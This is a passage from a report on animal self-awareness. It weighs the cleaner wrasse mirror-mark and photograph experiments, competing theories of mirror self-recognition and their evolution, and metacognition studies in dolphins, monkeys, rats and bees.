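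Gallup offered Buehler another explanation. Wrasses naturally look out for parasites on other fish, he said, and a wrasse might scrape its own throat to alert the fish in the mirror to a parasite on that fish's throat. Kohda replied that this does not explain why the wrasses looked in the mirror again after scraping. The reply is weak, because a fish that had signalled to another would also have reason to check for a reaction. In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, Gallup added that nothing in the experiment showed that wrasses realise they are causing the movements in the mirror.

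Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, were not convinced that wrasses recognise themselves. Before accepting that a species had passed, they wanted repeated studies, ideally by different laboratories, in which a reasonable number of animals succeeded. They also asked for experiments that would rule out other explanations.

The primatologist Frans de Waal argued in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019) that the injected gel probably irritates the fish. Wrasses did not scrape at transparent marks, so feeling the gel is not enough to make them scrape, but feeling a mark and seeing it together might be. Macaques that fail the ordinary test can pass when they also feel the mark, so de Waal placed the wrasses at the level of monkeys. He also suggested that scraping might be a fixed response to the sight of a parasite on what seemed to be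 another fish. Sierra Club's *“Self-Aware” Fish Raise Questions About Animal Cognition* compares this to people who start itching when they see a tick on someone else.

### New fish and new controls

*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022) describes experiments that addressed these objections. Team members who had not taken part in the first study repeated it with eight new fish, and six more fish received blue, green and brown marks in turn. All 14 scraped the brown mark when they could see it in the mirror.

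| What the fish had on its throat and saw | Fish | Mean throat scrapes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent mark, mirror | 8 | 0 |
| Brown mark, mirror covered | 14 | 0 |
| Brown mark, mirror, after at least a week with the mirror | 14 | 2.36 |
| Blue or green mark, mirror | 6 | 0 |
| Deep brown mark, mirror covered | 6 | 2.50 |
| Deep brown mark, mirror | 6 | 2.75 |
| Brown mark, first two hours with any mirror | 9 | 0.44 |
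| Brown mark, marked neighbour behind clear glass | 6 | 0 |

The first eight fish scraped the rest of their bodies about 3.5 times an hour in every condition, so seeing the mark did not simply make them scrape more all over. They also spent about three times as long upright near the mirror, where they could see their throats.

The deep marks address de Waal's point about irritation. When the researchers injected the gel about three millimetres into the throat, rather than less than one, the fish scraped as often without a mirror as with one, so a wrasse evidently does not need to see a mark to scrape it if it feels the mark strongly. The 14 fish with ordinary marks never scraped their throats without a mirror, so those marks probably do not itch much. Blue and green gel should have felt the same as brown, and the fish ignored both colours even though they could see them. But the blue and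 green marks did not look like parasites, so a faint irritation might still make a fish scrape when it also sees something that does.

The trials with marked neighbours are a better test of Gallup's explanation and of the idea that the itch is contagious. If wrasses scrape to warn another fish, or because the sight of its parasite makes them itch, they should also scrape when a real neighbour has a brown mark. None of the six did so in two hours, although all had earlier scraped in front of the mirror. However, a neighbour does not copy a wrasse's every movement as a reflection does, and a wrasse that takes its reflection for a strange fish might respond to it differently for that reason.

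The last control came from work on macaques, in which two animals that had grown used to their reflection became aggressive again when researchers moved the mirror to another side of the cage. Six wrasses attacked neither reflection when tested with a mirror at one end of a new tank and then with one at the other end. The wrasses could still have grown used to one particular "other" fish and recognised it wherever it appeared, a possibility acknowledged in the 2022 paper.

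These experiments do not show that wrasses know they are causing the image to move, which Gallup complained nobody had shown. A version of the chimpanzee experiment with live and delayed pictures could test this. If a wrasse relies on the match between its movements and those of the image, it should scrape less when the image lags by several seconds.

### Swapped faces

In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) used photographs to remove movement as a cue. In kinaesthetic visual matching, an animal links an image to its own body because the movements it sees match those it feels. A photograph does not move, so a wrasse that recognises itself in one must be using something else.

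Researchers showed ten wrasses that had never seen a mirror pictures of themselves and of strangers, and the fish attacked both. The wrasses then lived with a mirror and passed the mark test. Afterwards the researchers showed them four pictures, two of which combined one fish's face with another's body. They flipped the picture of each wrasse's own face left to right to match its reflection.

| Photograph | Attacks in five minutes, before the mirror | Attacks in five minutes, after the mark test |
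|---|---|---|
| Own face, own body | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Own face, stranger's body | Not tested | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face, own body | Not tested | 19.0 |
| Stranger's face, stranger's body | 26.6 | 20.2 |

The fish were therefore reacting to the face. They had learned their own face at the mirror, since before seeing it they had attacked their own picture as often as a stranger's. But a wrasse might spare its own face only because it had seen it so often. Territorial fish tolerate a neighbour that stays in its place but attack one that disappears and comes back, so the researchers tested this by hiding the neighbour or the mirror for a day and then showing each of eight fish a photograph. The fish attacked a stranger's face 17.5 times in five minutes, the neighbour's 9.1 times and their own 1.5 times.

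This does not fully distinguish self-recognition from familiarity. The fish had lived with a mirror for months but had seen that neighbour for only a few days. They might have been less aggressive toward their own face simply because they had seen it for longer and it had never hurt them.

The third experiment is the most informative. Eight wrasses that had lived with a mirror for a week saw a photograph of themselves with a brown mark on the throat, and six of them scraped their own throats. None did so when the photograph had no mark, or when it showed a marked neighbour they had also known for about a week. This result answers de Waal's point about irritation better than the injections do, because a photograph can show a fish a mark without any gel in its throat. It also counts against the idea that the scraping was a contagious itch or a signal to any familiar fish.

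The numbers are small, however. One fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three fish scraped only once in an hour. Each fish saw the marked picture of itself before the unmarked one, so it may have lost interest by the second day. The paper describes the eight fish as new to marks, but its film shows a wrasse that had passed the mirror test two months earlier and whose mark had faded. If that fish was one of the eight, it may still have had gel under its skin.

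Kohda and Bshary's team concluded that wrasses have a mental image of their own face and therefore have what Alain Morin calls private self-awareness, awareness of features that others cannot observe. Morin disagreed. In *Self-awareness in fish?* (2023) he pointed out that the researchers had observed scraping and a lack of attacks, not a mental image, and that some mechanism nobody has yet thought of could produce both. Even if the fish did have such an image, he added, it would be one tiny part of private self-awareness and would not show whether they have access to emotions, memories or thoughts. He made the same point in Scientific American's *This Tiny Fish Can Recognize Itself in Photos*, saying that in a photograph "you see your body".

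The swapped-face photographs do not resolve the issue Morin raised, because they show which part of the picture matters but not how the fish stores it. Wrasses also tell other wrasses apart by their faces, and they could store their own face in the same way. They would also need to link that face to their own throat, and the marked photographs are evidence that they do. If the result holds, the fish use a lasting record of their appearance both to decide whom to attack and to locate a mark on themselves. That would make the record a better candidate for an explicit self-representation than the cricket's filter, which has no known use outside hearing. The result is not evidence that the fish are aware of having the record.

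### Judging a rival's size

Wrasses rank by size, and the larger fish usually wins a fight. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, tested whether a wrasse could learn its own size from a mirror. They showed 15 wrasses photographs of strangers that were 10 per cent larger than the viewer, the same size or 10 per cent smaller. Eight of the fish then lived with a mirror for a week and passed the mark test, while the other seven had no mirror. All 15 then saw a new set of photographs.

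The researchers measured how long a fish first faced a picture with its fins spread, and treated a longer display as greater aggression. Before the mirror was introduced, the size of the stranger in the picture made no difference. Afterwards, the eight fish with a mirror displayed for less time at larger and same-sized strangers than at smaller ones, while the seven controls remained as aggressive as before. A partition kept the fish from seeing the mirror and the photograph at the same time, so they could not compare the two side by side. The fish with a mirror swam back and forth between it and the photograph most often when the stranger was larger, as if to check their own size again.

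The results have another possible explanation. A wrasse that takes its reflection for a rival spends its first days fighting an opponent of exactly its own size that never gives way. It could learn from this to avoid fish of that size or larger without learning that the opponent was itself, which would explain the drop in aggression towards same-sized strangers. Comparison with the control fish does not rule this out, because they met no rival during the week. A third group, with each fish kept beside a live wrasse of its own size for the week, could rule it out.

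The effect of size is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. It appeared when the researchers separately analysed the eight fish that had a mirror. When they analysed both groups together, they found that the mirror had lowered aggression, but found no clear evidence that it had made the fish more sensitive to size. In the separate analysis, differences between individual fish explained about 74 per cent of the variation, while the size of the photograph explained 14 per cent.

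Kobayashi and colleagues call the wrasse the first non-human animal shown to have private self-awareness. They count as mental states the wrasse's stored image of its body and the goals and intentions they infer from its visits to the mirror. But any other fish can see a wrasse's body size, and a wrasse can use a stored size to choose its fights without being aware of that stored size. The same is true of fruit flies, which remember something about their size and use it to decide which gaps to climb.

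### Marks before mirrors

Researchers usually give an animal days or weeks with a mirror before they mark it. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) instead marked nine wrasses that had never seen a mirror. They uncovered a mirror the next morning and filmed the fish for eight hours a day over five days.

Seven of the nine fish began by attacking their reflection, typically for about nine minutes. They then mostly kept away from the mirror. All nine then spent a median of 14 minutes approaching it, leaning or lining up alongside it, and gazing at the image. Six fish scraped their throats within two hours, the quickest about half an hour after first seeing the mirror. Each of the six began scraping only after its last bout of leaning and gazing, a median of about ten minutes later. A seventh fish scraped later, and two never did.

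Sogawa and colleagues interpret the leaning and gazing as contingency testing, and think a fish has recognised itself by the time it first scrapes. The dashes and other odd movements came later, mostly from the second day on. The team's earlier papers called these movements contingency testing, but Sogawa and colleagues now think the fish already recognise themselves by then and are exploring the mirror. They also found that after the first scrape, the fish touched the glass more gently and swam more slowly than during the early attacks.

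On the third and fourth days, three fish picked up pieces of shrimp, carried them 10 to 25 centimetres upwards and dropped them beside the mirror. They followed the sinking shrimp down, touching the glass with their mouths. Sogawa and colleagues think that the fish were testing how the mirror treats objects other than themselves. This is possible, but three fish is a small sample. The researchers also filmed comparison fish without a mirror for only two hours, whereas the three fish took days to begin. Even if the interpretation is right, the behaviour shows an interest in how mirrors work and is little evidence of whether the fish recognise themselves.

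Sogawa and colleagues infer from the speed of the first scrape that wrasses are self-aware before they ever see a mirror. They argue that learning could not work so fast, so the mirror must reveal an existing sense of self. They call their procedure novel, but the 2022 experiments included almost the same one. In those experiments, researchers marked nine wrasses that had never seen a mirror and filmed their first two hours with one, and five of the nine scraped. Across both studies, 11 of 18 such fish scraped within two hours.

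In 2022 the team predicted that wrasses without mirror experience would scrape less. Gallup's chimpanzees without such experience had ignored their marks, and he and Anderson held that an animal should not pass the mark test before it has learned about its reflection. The inexperienced wrasses did scrape less, but the team warned that sceptics would see the five that scraped early as evidence that scraping does not depend on self-recognition. By 2025, the team was using a nearly identical result as its main evidence that wrasses have a sense of self before they see a mirror.

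Inexperienced wrasses should scrape early whether they recognise themselves quickly or simply react to the sight of a parasite on a nearby fish, so the speed of scraping does not distinguish these explanations. The order of events is better evidence. A simple reaction should begin as soon as the fish sees the mark, but the wrasses fought, withdrew and inspected the image before they scraped. This favours self-recognition, though perhaps only slightly, since a wrasse fighting its reflection mouth to mouth may not see the reflection's throat.

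The 2022 paper also noted that it would help to settle the question to know what inexperienced wrasses *without* a mark do in their first hour or two at a mirror. Sogawa and colleagues marked all nine of their fish, so this comparison is still missing. Inexperienced fish with a blue mark would also be useful, because they could see the mark but it wouldn't look like a parasite to remove.

It is also unclear whether learning must be slow. Kohda and Bshary's team note that wrasse can form long-term memories after a single trial, and 14 minutes of gazing gives a fish many chances to match its movements with those in the mirror. This matching requires signals about its own movements, which most animals probably have. Fast self-recognition is therefore good evidence that the fish had a model of its moving body before it saw the mirror, but the timing alone does not show that it was already aware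 of itself.

### One laboratory

All these experiments come from Kohda's laboratory in Osaka, and he is an author of every paper that reports them. Redouan Bshary, a Swiss specialist on cleaner wrasses, praised the first study before joining the team for the later ones. The 2022 repeat used new fish and new observers but the same laboratory and methods. No other group appears to have published a repeat of the mark test on this species, so the work does not yet meet Gallup and Anderson's wish for results from different laboratories. Such repeats matter because when a second group tried the magpie experiment, none of its eight birds passed.

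In *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) count 37 of 38 wrasses as passing when they had a brown mark and a mirror along a whole side of the tank, a far higher share than in any other species with a comparable sample. The count evidently excludes fish that were already marked when they first saw a mirror. Of those, 7 of 18 did not scrape within two hours. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure how experienced fish perform, but the resulting figure should not be taken as the pass rate for the species.

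A repeat would also need to guard against bias in counting the scrapes. An observer has to decide whether a quick rub against a rock touched the throat or the side of the face, and can usually tell which condition the fish is in from the uncovered mirror. In the 2022 experiments, members of the team counted the scrapes and Kohda checked them. For the tests with photographs, two members of the team scored 5 of 16 videos without knowing the condition, and their counts almost always agreed. An outside group could crop the mirror out of the film before anyone scores it. The test should be cheap to run elsewhere, since the fish come from ordinary aquarium dealers and the gel is a commercial product for tagging fish.

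## What recognising a reflection requires

Even if other laboratories confirm that wrasses scrape at marks they can see only in a mirror, it will be unclear what the scraping shows about the fish. The same problem applies to chimpanzees, although there is strong evidence that some of them use mirrors to inspect their bodies. Researchers who accept these results disagree about what an animal must represent to produce them. Their disagreement is easier to follow if one separates the steps involved in passing the mirror test.

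### The steps to a pass

An animal that sees a mirror for the first time has to work out what it is looking at. *Multisensory integration and belief in the self* describes an imaginary macaque at this stage. The macaque infers that the image is alive because it moves, and that it could be a threat or a partner because it looks like a monkey. The macaque is not yet representing anything about itself.

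The animal then has to notice that the image moves when it does. This takes a signal about its own movements, such as a corollary discharge or feedback from its joints, and some measure of how closely the image's movements match its own in time. Monkeys can do this. Anderson and Gallup (2011), in *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*, describe capuchins that distinguished live video of themselves from video delayed by one second but showed no explicit sign of self-recognition. De Waal mentions macaques that could tell a cursor they controlled from one that moved on its own, though a monkey can learn that it controls a cursor without taking the cursor to be itself.

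Next the animal has to link the image to its own body, so it needs a representation of that body to compare with what it sees. Researchers disagree most about this step.

To find the mark, a chimpanzee has to match a red patch in the mirror to a place on its own brow, which it cannot see directly, and move its hand there. It must also notice that the patch is new, so it needs some expectation about how it looks. The philosopher Alexandria Boyle, in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification*, cites an experiment in which researchers secretly changed infants' clothing before marking them. The infants did worse on the test, but much better once they had been able to see what they were wearing. The animal also has to care enough about the mark to touch it.

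Boyle describes how Shoji Itakura taught Japanese macaques to use a mirror to choose a box that held food and to press lit keys in the right order. The macaques still failed tests of self-recognition. Monkeys can therefore detect that an image follows their movements and use a mirror to guide their hands, but they do not connect the image with themselves.

An animal might also touch its mark without recognising the reflection as its own. Boyle imagines one thinking "that guy's marked – maybe I am too?" and checking its own face. Which side it checks could help test this possibility. A mark on a chimpanzee's right brow appears on its right in a mirror, but a real chimpanzee facing it with a mark in that position would be marked on the left brow. An ape that took the reflection for another ape and checked the corresponding brow should therefore reach for its own left brow, which is unmarked.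 The chimpanzees in the 1997 comparison of marked and unmarked skin touched almost only the marked side. This counts against Boyle's scenario, unless apes copy a facing animal as people often do, by moving the arm on the same side as the one they see.

### Gallup: a concept of oneself

Gallup gives the most demanding account of what an animal needs to link its reflection to its own body. Gallup and colleagues define self-awareness, in its simplest form, as the ability to become the object of one's own attention. They argue that an animal must have a sense of self before it meets a mirror, because otherwise it could not work out who it was seeing. According to Boyle, Gallup held in a 1998 paper that this sense of self includes an identity, a sense of continuing through time and a sense of being an agent.

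An animal with such a self-concept could use its own experience to understand others. If you see someone carrying a large box towards a door, you may hold the door open because you have been in the same position. Gallup and colleagues therefore predict that species that fail to recognise themselves will also lack sympathy, gratitude, grudges and intentional deception.

They support this with evidence from children, who show embarrassment and use personal pronouns only after they begin to recognise themselves. Toddlers who recognise themselves are also more likely to help or comfort a mother who pretends to be upset. But many abilities emerge in the second year of life without depending on one another. When discussing another ability linked to self-recognition, Gallup and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can rarely rule out age as the explanation.

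Their evidence from autism is also weaker than it looks. They point out that autistic children have difficulty inferring what others think and that some are late to recognise themselves. But they put the share who never do at no more than 30 per cent, so at least 70 per cent eventually do. If many of those children also have difficulty inferring what others think, recognising oneself does not guarantee insight into other minds.

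Boyle objects that the mirror task does not involve any of the animal's mental properties. To pass, an ape has to use its sight and its sense of movement, but it does not have to think about them. The philosopher Stephane Savanah has defended a view like Gallup's. He argues that an animal that passes treats the reflection as a symbol, which requires concepts, and that any creature with concepts has a concept of itself as an agent. Boyle replies that treating a painting as standing for a person is different from classifying it as a painting, and only classifying takes concepts in Savanah's sense. A creature might also understand blades and cutting without knowing that agents have minds, or that it is an agent itself.

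The strongest evidence against Gallup's view would be a species that reliably recognises itself but shows no sign of tracking what others want or know. Wrasses would not be a clear example, because Kohda and colleagues cite evidence that these fish have some basic ability to take another's perspective.

### Mitchell and Morin: matching what is seen to what is felt

The psychologist Robert Mitchell explains self-recognition by kinaesthetic visual matching. On his account, as Boyle presents it, an animal uses the feeling of its movements to form a rough visual image of its own outline, which changes as it moves. It also learns that mirrors show the things in front of them. When the reflection resembles the outline and moves with it, the animal infers that the reflection shows its own body. The animal has a representation of itself but does not need to think about that representation. Morin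 likewise thinks matching involves only features that others can observe, so passing the mirror test is no evidence that an animal attends to its inner life.

Mitchell's account explains why animals make odd movements in front of a mirror and why touch helps monkeys learn to find marks on themselves. Chang's macaques learned to do this after researchers paired a spot they could see in the mirror with one they could feel. Mitchell thinks monkeys lack this connection between what they see and what they feel.

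Recognition of a still image would count against matching as a complete explanation, because a still image does not move with the animal. The best candidates for such recognition are the wrasses that scraped their throats after seeing a marked photograph of themselves, but they had first learned their faces at a mirror, perhaps by matching. The experiment with infants' clothing suggests that children also use a memory of how they look, since a child's movements match her reflection whatever she is wearing. Mitchell has criticised the study, however.

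The psychologist Josef Perner proposed a related account, in which a child needs one model of herself as she is and another of herself as she appears in the mirror, and has to be able to compare the two. The account does not specify where her knowledge of her appearance comes from.

Boyle thinks neither account explains why monkeys fail to recognise their own reflections. Monkeys can see much of their own bodies, so it is unclear why an outline based on felt movement should help them when sight does not. They can also compare other objects with those objects' reflections, so it is unclear why they should have special trouble doing the same with themselves.

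### Povinelli: a body the animal can control

Daniel Povinelli, who trained under Gallup, once shared much of his view. Discover's *The Tarzan Syndrome* reports that Povinelli and others took apes' exploration of their bodies at a mirror as a sign of at least rudimentary self-awareness. According to Nautilus, he has since concluded that a chimpanzee can pass the mirror test without an integrated sense of self. It has to notice that the body in the mirror looks and moves like its own, then connect a spot on that body with a possible spot on itself. The ape could treat the reflection as an odd object that it controls and consults, without recognising the reflection as itself.

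Povinelli suggests that apes evolved a keen awareness of their limbs when their tree-dwelling ancestors grew larger and found it harder to move through the branches. Gallup instead suggests that self-awareness helped great apes manage complex social lives. Orangutans fit Povinelli's idea better, because they are large, live in trees and are fairly solitary. Secure evidence that dolphins or wrasses recognise their reflections would show that climbing cannot be the only origin of the ability.

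The account is hard to test with a mirror, because an ape that only uses the image as a guide will reach for the same brow as one that recognises itself. The two should differ when the ape cannot control the image, as with a photograph. If control is what links the image to the body, a photograph of the ape with a mark on its face should not make it check its own face. Chimpanzees have responded to video of themselves delayed by up to four seconds, but they could still have noticed that the image followed their movements. Even a response to a photograph would not rule out a weaker version of the account, in which resemblance alone prompts the ape to check.

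### Kohda: a remembered face

Kohda and colleagues propose that a wrasse compares its reflection with a stored image of its own face, as people do. Many fish, as well as paper wasps, recognise other individuals by their faces. Two species of fish also show the face inversion effect, a difficulty in recognising upside-down faces, which in people is a sign of seeing the face as a whole. An animal that already remembers its neighbours' faces would have to store only one more, its own. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, by the same group, acknowledges that researchers do not know which features or mechanisms most other species use to recognise faces.

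Recognition without a stored face would count against this account, and the wrasses may provide an example. Kohda and colleagues found that fish without mirror experience attacked photographs of themselves as readily as photographs of strangers, so they apparently had no memory of their own faces. Yet in Sogawa and colleagues' experiment, some fish scraped their marks within two hours of first seeing a mirror. If those fish recognised themselves, they must have relied on something other than a stored face.

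The most obvious way a wrasse could first link the image to its body is by matching movements. It could then remember the face and rely on that memory later. In that case, Mitchell's account would explain how recognition begins, and Kohda's how it continues. But a memory of the face does not include the information that the face is the wrasse's own.

### Boyle: "that's me"

Boyle begins with a simpler kind of first-person thought, which she thinks most animals have. A hungry animal does not first detect that somebody is hungry and then work out who. Information from its joints can only be about the animal itself, and when it sees a tree nearby, it sees the tree from its own position. Like the thought "I am in pain", these thoughts are immune to error through misidentification. Boyle calls the ability to have such thoughts subjective self-awareness.

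Recognising a reflection is more like seeing a broken arm in Wittgenstein's tangle of bodies, because the viewer has to work out whose it is and could be wrong. Boyle compares the problem to the story in which Winnie-the-Pooh follows tracks around a thicket, believing that a "woozle" made them, until Christopher Robin tells him that he has been walking in circles. Like Perry in the supermarket, Pooh needs to realise that he is the one he is tracking. He does not need to learn anything new about his feet or his mind. An animal that recognises its reflection likewise needs a thought that we would express as "that's me". Boyle calls the ability to have such thoughts objective self-awareness.

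The thought is difficult because it joins two different kinds of representation. When an animal feels hungry or moves, it represents itself without describing what kind of thing it is. But it sees the image in the mirror as an object with a shape, a colour and a location. To recognise the image as itself, the animal has to treat itself as one object among others. A monkey can use a mirror to find food without recognising itself, because matching a banana to its reflection only requires connecting two views of an object. Boyle's distinction would also explain why monkeys investigate marks on their wrists but not on their brows, since she accepts that an animal sees its own limbs directly as its own.

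Boyle agrees with Gallup's critics that passing the mirror test does not require knowledge of one's own mind, but she denies that knowledge of one's body is enough. Bodily evidence, such as the match between its own movements and the reflection's, can lead an animal to the thought "that's me", but the thought need not describe the body or the mind. She does not claim that the animal has a full concept of itself that it can combine with any other concept, though she thinks self-identification may be a step towards planning, remembering one's past and understanding other minds.

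In this report's terms, the thought "that's me" would be an explicit self-representation, because it connects a state that stands for the animal with information from a new source. It would not be reflective self-awareness, since an ape could identify itself with the body in the mirror without thinking of itself as the one who sees it.

Boyle's argument depends heavily on monkeys failing to recognise their reflections. She rejects the simpler accounts mainly because monkeys seem to have everything those accounts require. If Chang's results hold up, Boyle suggests, training may be able to develop objective self-awareness. A simpler reading is that the macaques lacked a link between seen and felt touch, and the training supplied it.

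Povinelli's ape is the harder case for Boyle. It uses the reflection as a guide to its own body, which could explain both touching marks and picking teeth. Boyle can answer that monkeys also use mirrors to guide their hands but do not inspect themselves. This difference shows that self-recognising apes have something monkeys lack, but it could be an interest in their own appearance rather than an identifying thought. Better evidence would come from an animal that learned a fact about itself from its reflection and used it elsewhere. The wrasses that judged rivals by size after a week with a mirror may have done this, but they may instead have learned to avoid fish as large as the rival they thought they had seen in the mirror.

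### Four evolutionary hypotheses

Researchers also disagree about when self-recognition evolved. De Waal calls Gallup's view a "Big Bang" theory because it implies that the ability arose suddenly in very few species. Kohda and colleagues compare this view with three alternatives, including their own.

| Hypothesis | What it predicts | If many failures are false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Single origin in great apes | Great apes can recognise themselves unless their lineage lost the ability; other animals cannot | Even one monkey species that recognises itself would be a serious problem |
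| Gradual levels | Many species show partial understanding, and training can raise their performance | Some species would move up, but the levels could remain |
| Independent origins | Apes, elephants, dolphins and crows recognise themselves; small-brained relatives do not | The link with large brains would weaken |
| Shared vertebrate ancestry | Most vertebrates have the underlying ability | The prediction would be correct |

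A false negative occurs when an animal that recognises itself fails the test. The case for a single origin of self-recognition rests on monkeys having failed under many conditions. Anderson and Gallup list failures after years of exposure to mirrors, with angled and portable mirrors, and after training to touch marks. Capuchins that had learned to touch marks on visible parts of their bodies did not use a mirror to find marks on their faces. Pig-tailed macaques failed even with marks on their bodies, so reluctance to look at a face cannot be the whole explanation. Gorillas are a problem for the single-origin hypothesis because, if it is right, they must have lost the ability or seldom develop it.

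De Waal argues that complex abilities evolve in small steps and that every animal needs some kind of self-concept, if only to know whether a branch will bear its weight. Robins keep attacking their reflections, cats and dogs learn to ignore theirs, and some monkeys and parrots use mirrors to find things. Apes rank highest because they explore and play with their reflections. Suma, an orangutan in a German zoo, for example, put lettuce leaves on her head and looked at herself in a mirror. *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror* places macaques, capuchins, nutcrackers and pigeons among the animals with an intermediate understanding of mirrors.

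De Waal's best evidence for an intermediate level comes from capuchins. Females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with a strange monkey, and males about 11 times as much. The difference appeared when they first saw a mirror, so they had not learned it during the experiment. Anderson and Gallup reply that a reflection is an unusual companion that only copies, so an animal can treat it differently from a stranger without recognising itself. De Waal accepts this, but they disagree about whether the intermediate state is a step towards self-recognition, and the capuchin results do not settle that question.

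The gradual view also tends to put an animal's understanding of mirrors and its self-awareness on a single scale. A parrot could understand mirrors well but know little about itself. De Waal himself recommends tests without mirrors, such as those in which an elephant's own body is the obstacle.

If self-recognition evolved separately in several large-brained groups, it should depend on brain size or a complex social life. Kohda and colleagues object that magpies have passed the mirror test while ravens and parrots have not, and that wrasses have ordinary-sized brains for fish. They concede that the data are compatible with repeated origins and that social life might matter. A cleaner wrasse can have 3,000 encounters a day with its clients, which may chase it if it eats their protective mucus instead of their parasites.

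One hypothesis is that self-awareness already existed in the fish that were the last common ancestors of modern bony fishes and land vertebrates. If apes, elephants, dolphins, magpies and wrasses all recognise themselves, the ability could have evolved five times, or once in a distant ancestor. A single ancient origin requires many later losses if the failures of other species are genuine, but almost none if they are false negatives. The hypothesis therefore depends on most failures being misleading and on the positive results being right, and several of the positive results rest on one or two animals.

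### Can failures be discounted?

Kohda and colleagues have good reasons to distrust failures in the mark test. They estimate that only about 30 to 40 per cent of individuals pass even in species such as chimpanzees, and think it irrational to infer that the rest have no self-awareness. Their wrasses ignored blue and green marks but scraped at brown ones, so a test with only blue or green marks would have suggested that the species cannot recognise itself. They suspect that most experiments used marks that meant nothing to the animals.

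Their main example, the gorilla, is less straightforward. They describe Koko as the only exception among many gorillas that failed, but Murray and colleagues include a study by Lethmate in which two of four gorillas showed self-recognition on a mark test. That result still supports the idea that gorillas' failures can be misleading, but not the claim that a gorilla needs an upbringing as unusual as Koko's to succeed.

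Controls can answer some of these doubts. *Wild recognition* (2025) reports 135 tests on 51 wild baboons, using a laser pointer to make the mark. The control tests showed that the baboons were interested in the spot, so if a baboon ignored one on its face, indifference would be a poor explanation.

Kohda and colleagues go further and propose that using a mirror as a tool implies self-recognition. Pigs, sea lions, New Caledonian crows and several monkeys can use mirrors to get information although they fail the mark test. Kohda and colleagues argue that these animals have probably recognised themselves before they use the mirror this way, because they first stop treating the reflection as a rival and test whether it follows their movements. Sogawa and colleagues infer the same order from wrasses, which scraped their marks before they began to explore how the mirror worked. But none of the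 wrasses had to use the mirror to find anything, and an animal need not use its own image to find food with a mirror.

An experiment with common marmosets is strong evidence against the proposal. The marmosets had long experience of mirrors and could use them to reach hidden food. The researchers marked them with chocolate cream, a food they prized, which gave them a much better reason to respond than dye would. The marmosets did not use the mirror to find the chocolate on themselves, but tried to eat it off the reflection.

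Kohda and colleagues point out that nobody had first trained the marmosets to eat chocolate from parts of their bodies they could see. They also find it puzzling that a marmoset would approach a stranger to eat from its head. But they concede that using a mirror as a tool may be separable from self-recognition. If so, we can no longer infer from the many species that use mirrors that their failures on the mark test are false negatives.

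Researchers can still test the hypothesis of shared ancestry by repeating the mark test with marks that matter to each species. Kohda and colleagues suggest testing other social fish, sharks, rays and paper wasps. For a failure to count against a species, researchers would have to show that the animals remove the same mark from a part of the body they can see, and agree before the test that ignoring the mark at the mirror will count as a failure.

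## Awareness of one's own knowledge and memory

Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own knowledge, memory or confidence. An ape that looks inside a container because it doesn't know where the food is seems to use information about its own mind. This is closer to reflective self-awareness than learning about its body from a mirror. Animals cannot say that they are unsure, so researchers study metacognition by giving them a way to act on their uncertainty.

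These experiments are the closest available test of reflective self-awareness, but they are indirect. An animal might respond to the state of its knowledge without representing that state as its own, just as it can use signals from its joints without representing the joints as its own.

### The option to decline

In the most common design, the animal can skip a test that it expects to fail:

1. The animal learns a task with right and wrong answers, such as picking out a picture it saw earlier. A right answer earns a large reward, and a wrong one earns nothing.
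2. The researchers make some trials harder, for example by lengthening the delay before the test.
3. On most trials they add an extra response that skips the test, usually for a small but certain reward.
4. On the other trials they leave this response out, so the animal has to take the test.

An animal that monitors its memory should skip hard tests more often than easy ones, and do better on tests it chooses to take than on tests it has to take. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 per cent of trials and otherwise guesses among four pictures. If it has to take every test, it is right on 70 per cent of trials (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25). If it skips exactly the tests where it has forgotten the picture, it is right on every test it takes. If it skips 40 per cent of tests at random, it still scores 70 per cent on the rest.

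### What dolphins, macaques, rats and bees did

In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues tested a bottlenose dolphin named Natua. He had to make one response to a tone of 2,100 hertz and another to any lower tone. A third response let him escape to an easier trial. Smith and colleagues (2019) report that he used the third response mainly for the tones he found hard to tell from 2,100 hertz, those just below it. Human listeners did nearly the same in a similar test.

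Natua also wavered between the responses, and he wavered most at the pitches where he used the escape response most. In the University at Buffalo's *Evidence Points to Conscious 'Metacognition' in Some Nonhuman Animals* (2009), Smith recalls that when Natua was certain, he swam to his choice so fast that his bow wave soaked the electronics.

In an experiment Robert Hampton published in 2001, two rhesus macaques saw a picture and, after a delay, had to find it among four. On some trials they could decline the test, but they had to decide before the four pictures appeared. Crystal (2019) presents the results for one monkey, which declined more tests after long delays and was more accurate on tests it had chosen than on tests it had to take, especially after long delays. This monkey met all of Hampton's criteria, and the other met all but one. When Hampton showed no picture at the start of a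 trial, the monkeys had nothing to remember and declined more often.

In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal trained rats to classify noises lasting 2 to 8 seconds as short or long. Noises near 4 seconds were the hardest to classify. A right answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and skipping the test earned three. The rats skipped the test most often after the hard noises, which they also got wrong most often when they had to answer.

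Honey bees also avoid hard choices. In experiments by Clint Perry and Andrew Barron, bees had to learn whether sugar lay above or below a visual reference mark. The trials ranged from easy to impossible, according to Discover's *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices* (2013). Perry and Barron's 2013 paper of the same title reports that the bees opted out more often on hard trials, did better when they had that option, and carried the habit over to a new task. Their earlier conference abstract, *Honey bees avoiding decisions* (2012), attributes this pattern to only a subset of the bees. Pigeons have not reliably shown the same pattern.

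### How a simple learning rule can decline hard tests

*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they start using the skip option strategically. Over so many trials, an animal could learn which stimuli tend to lead to a reward. In 2012 the psychologist Mike Le Pelley showed that simple reinforcement learning could reproduce much of the evidence for metacognition in animals.

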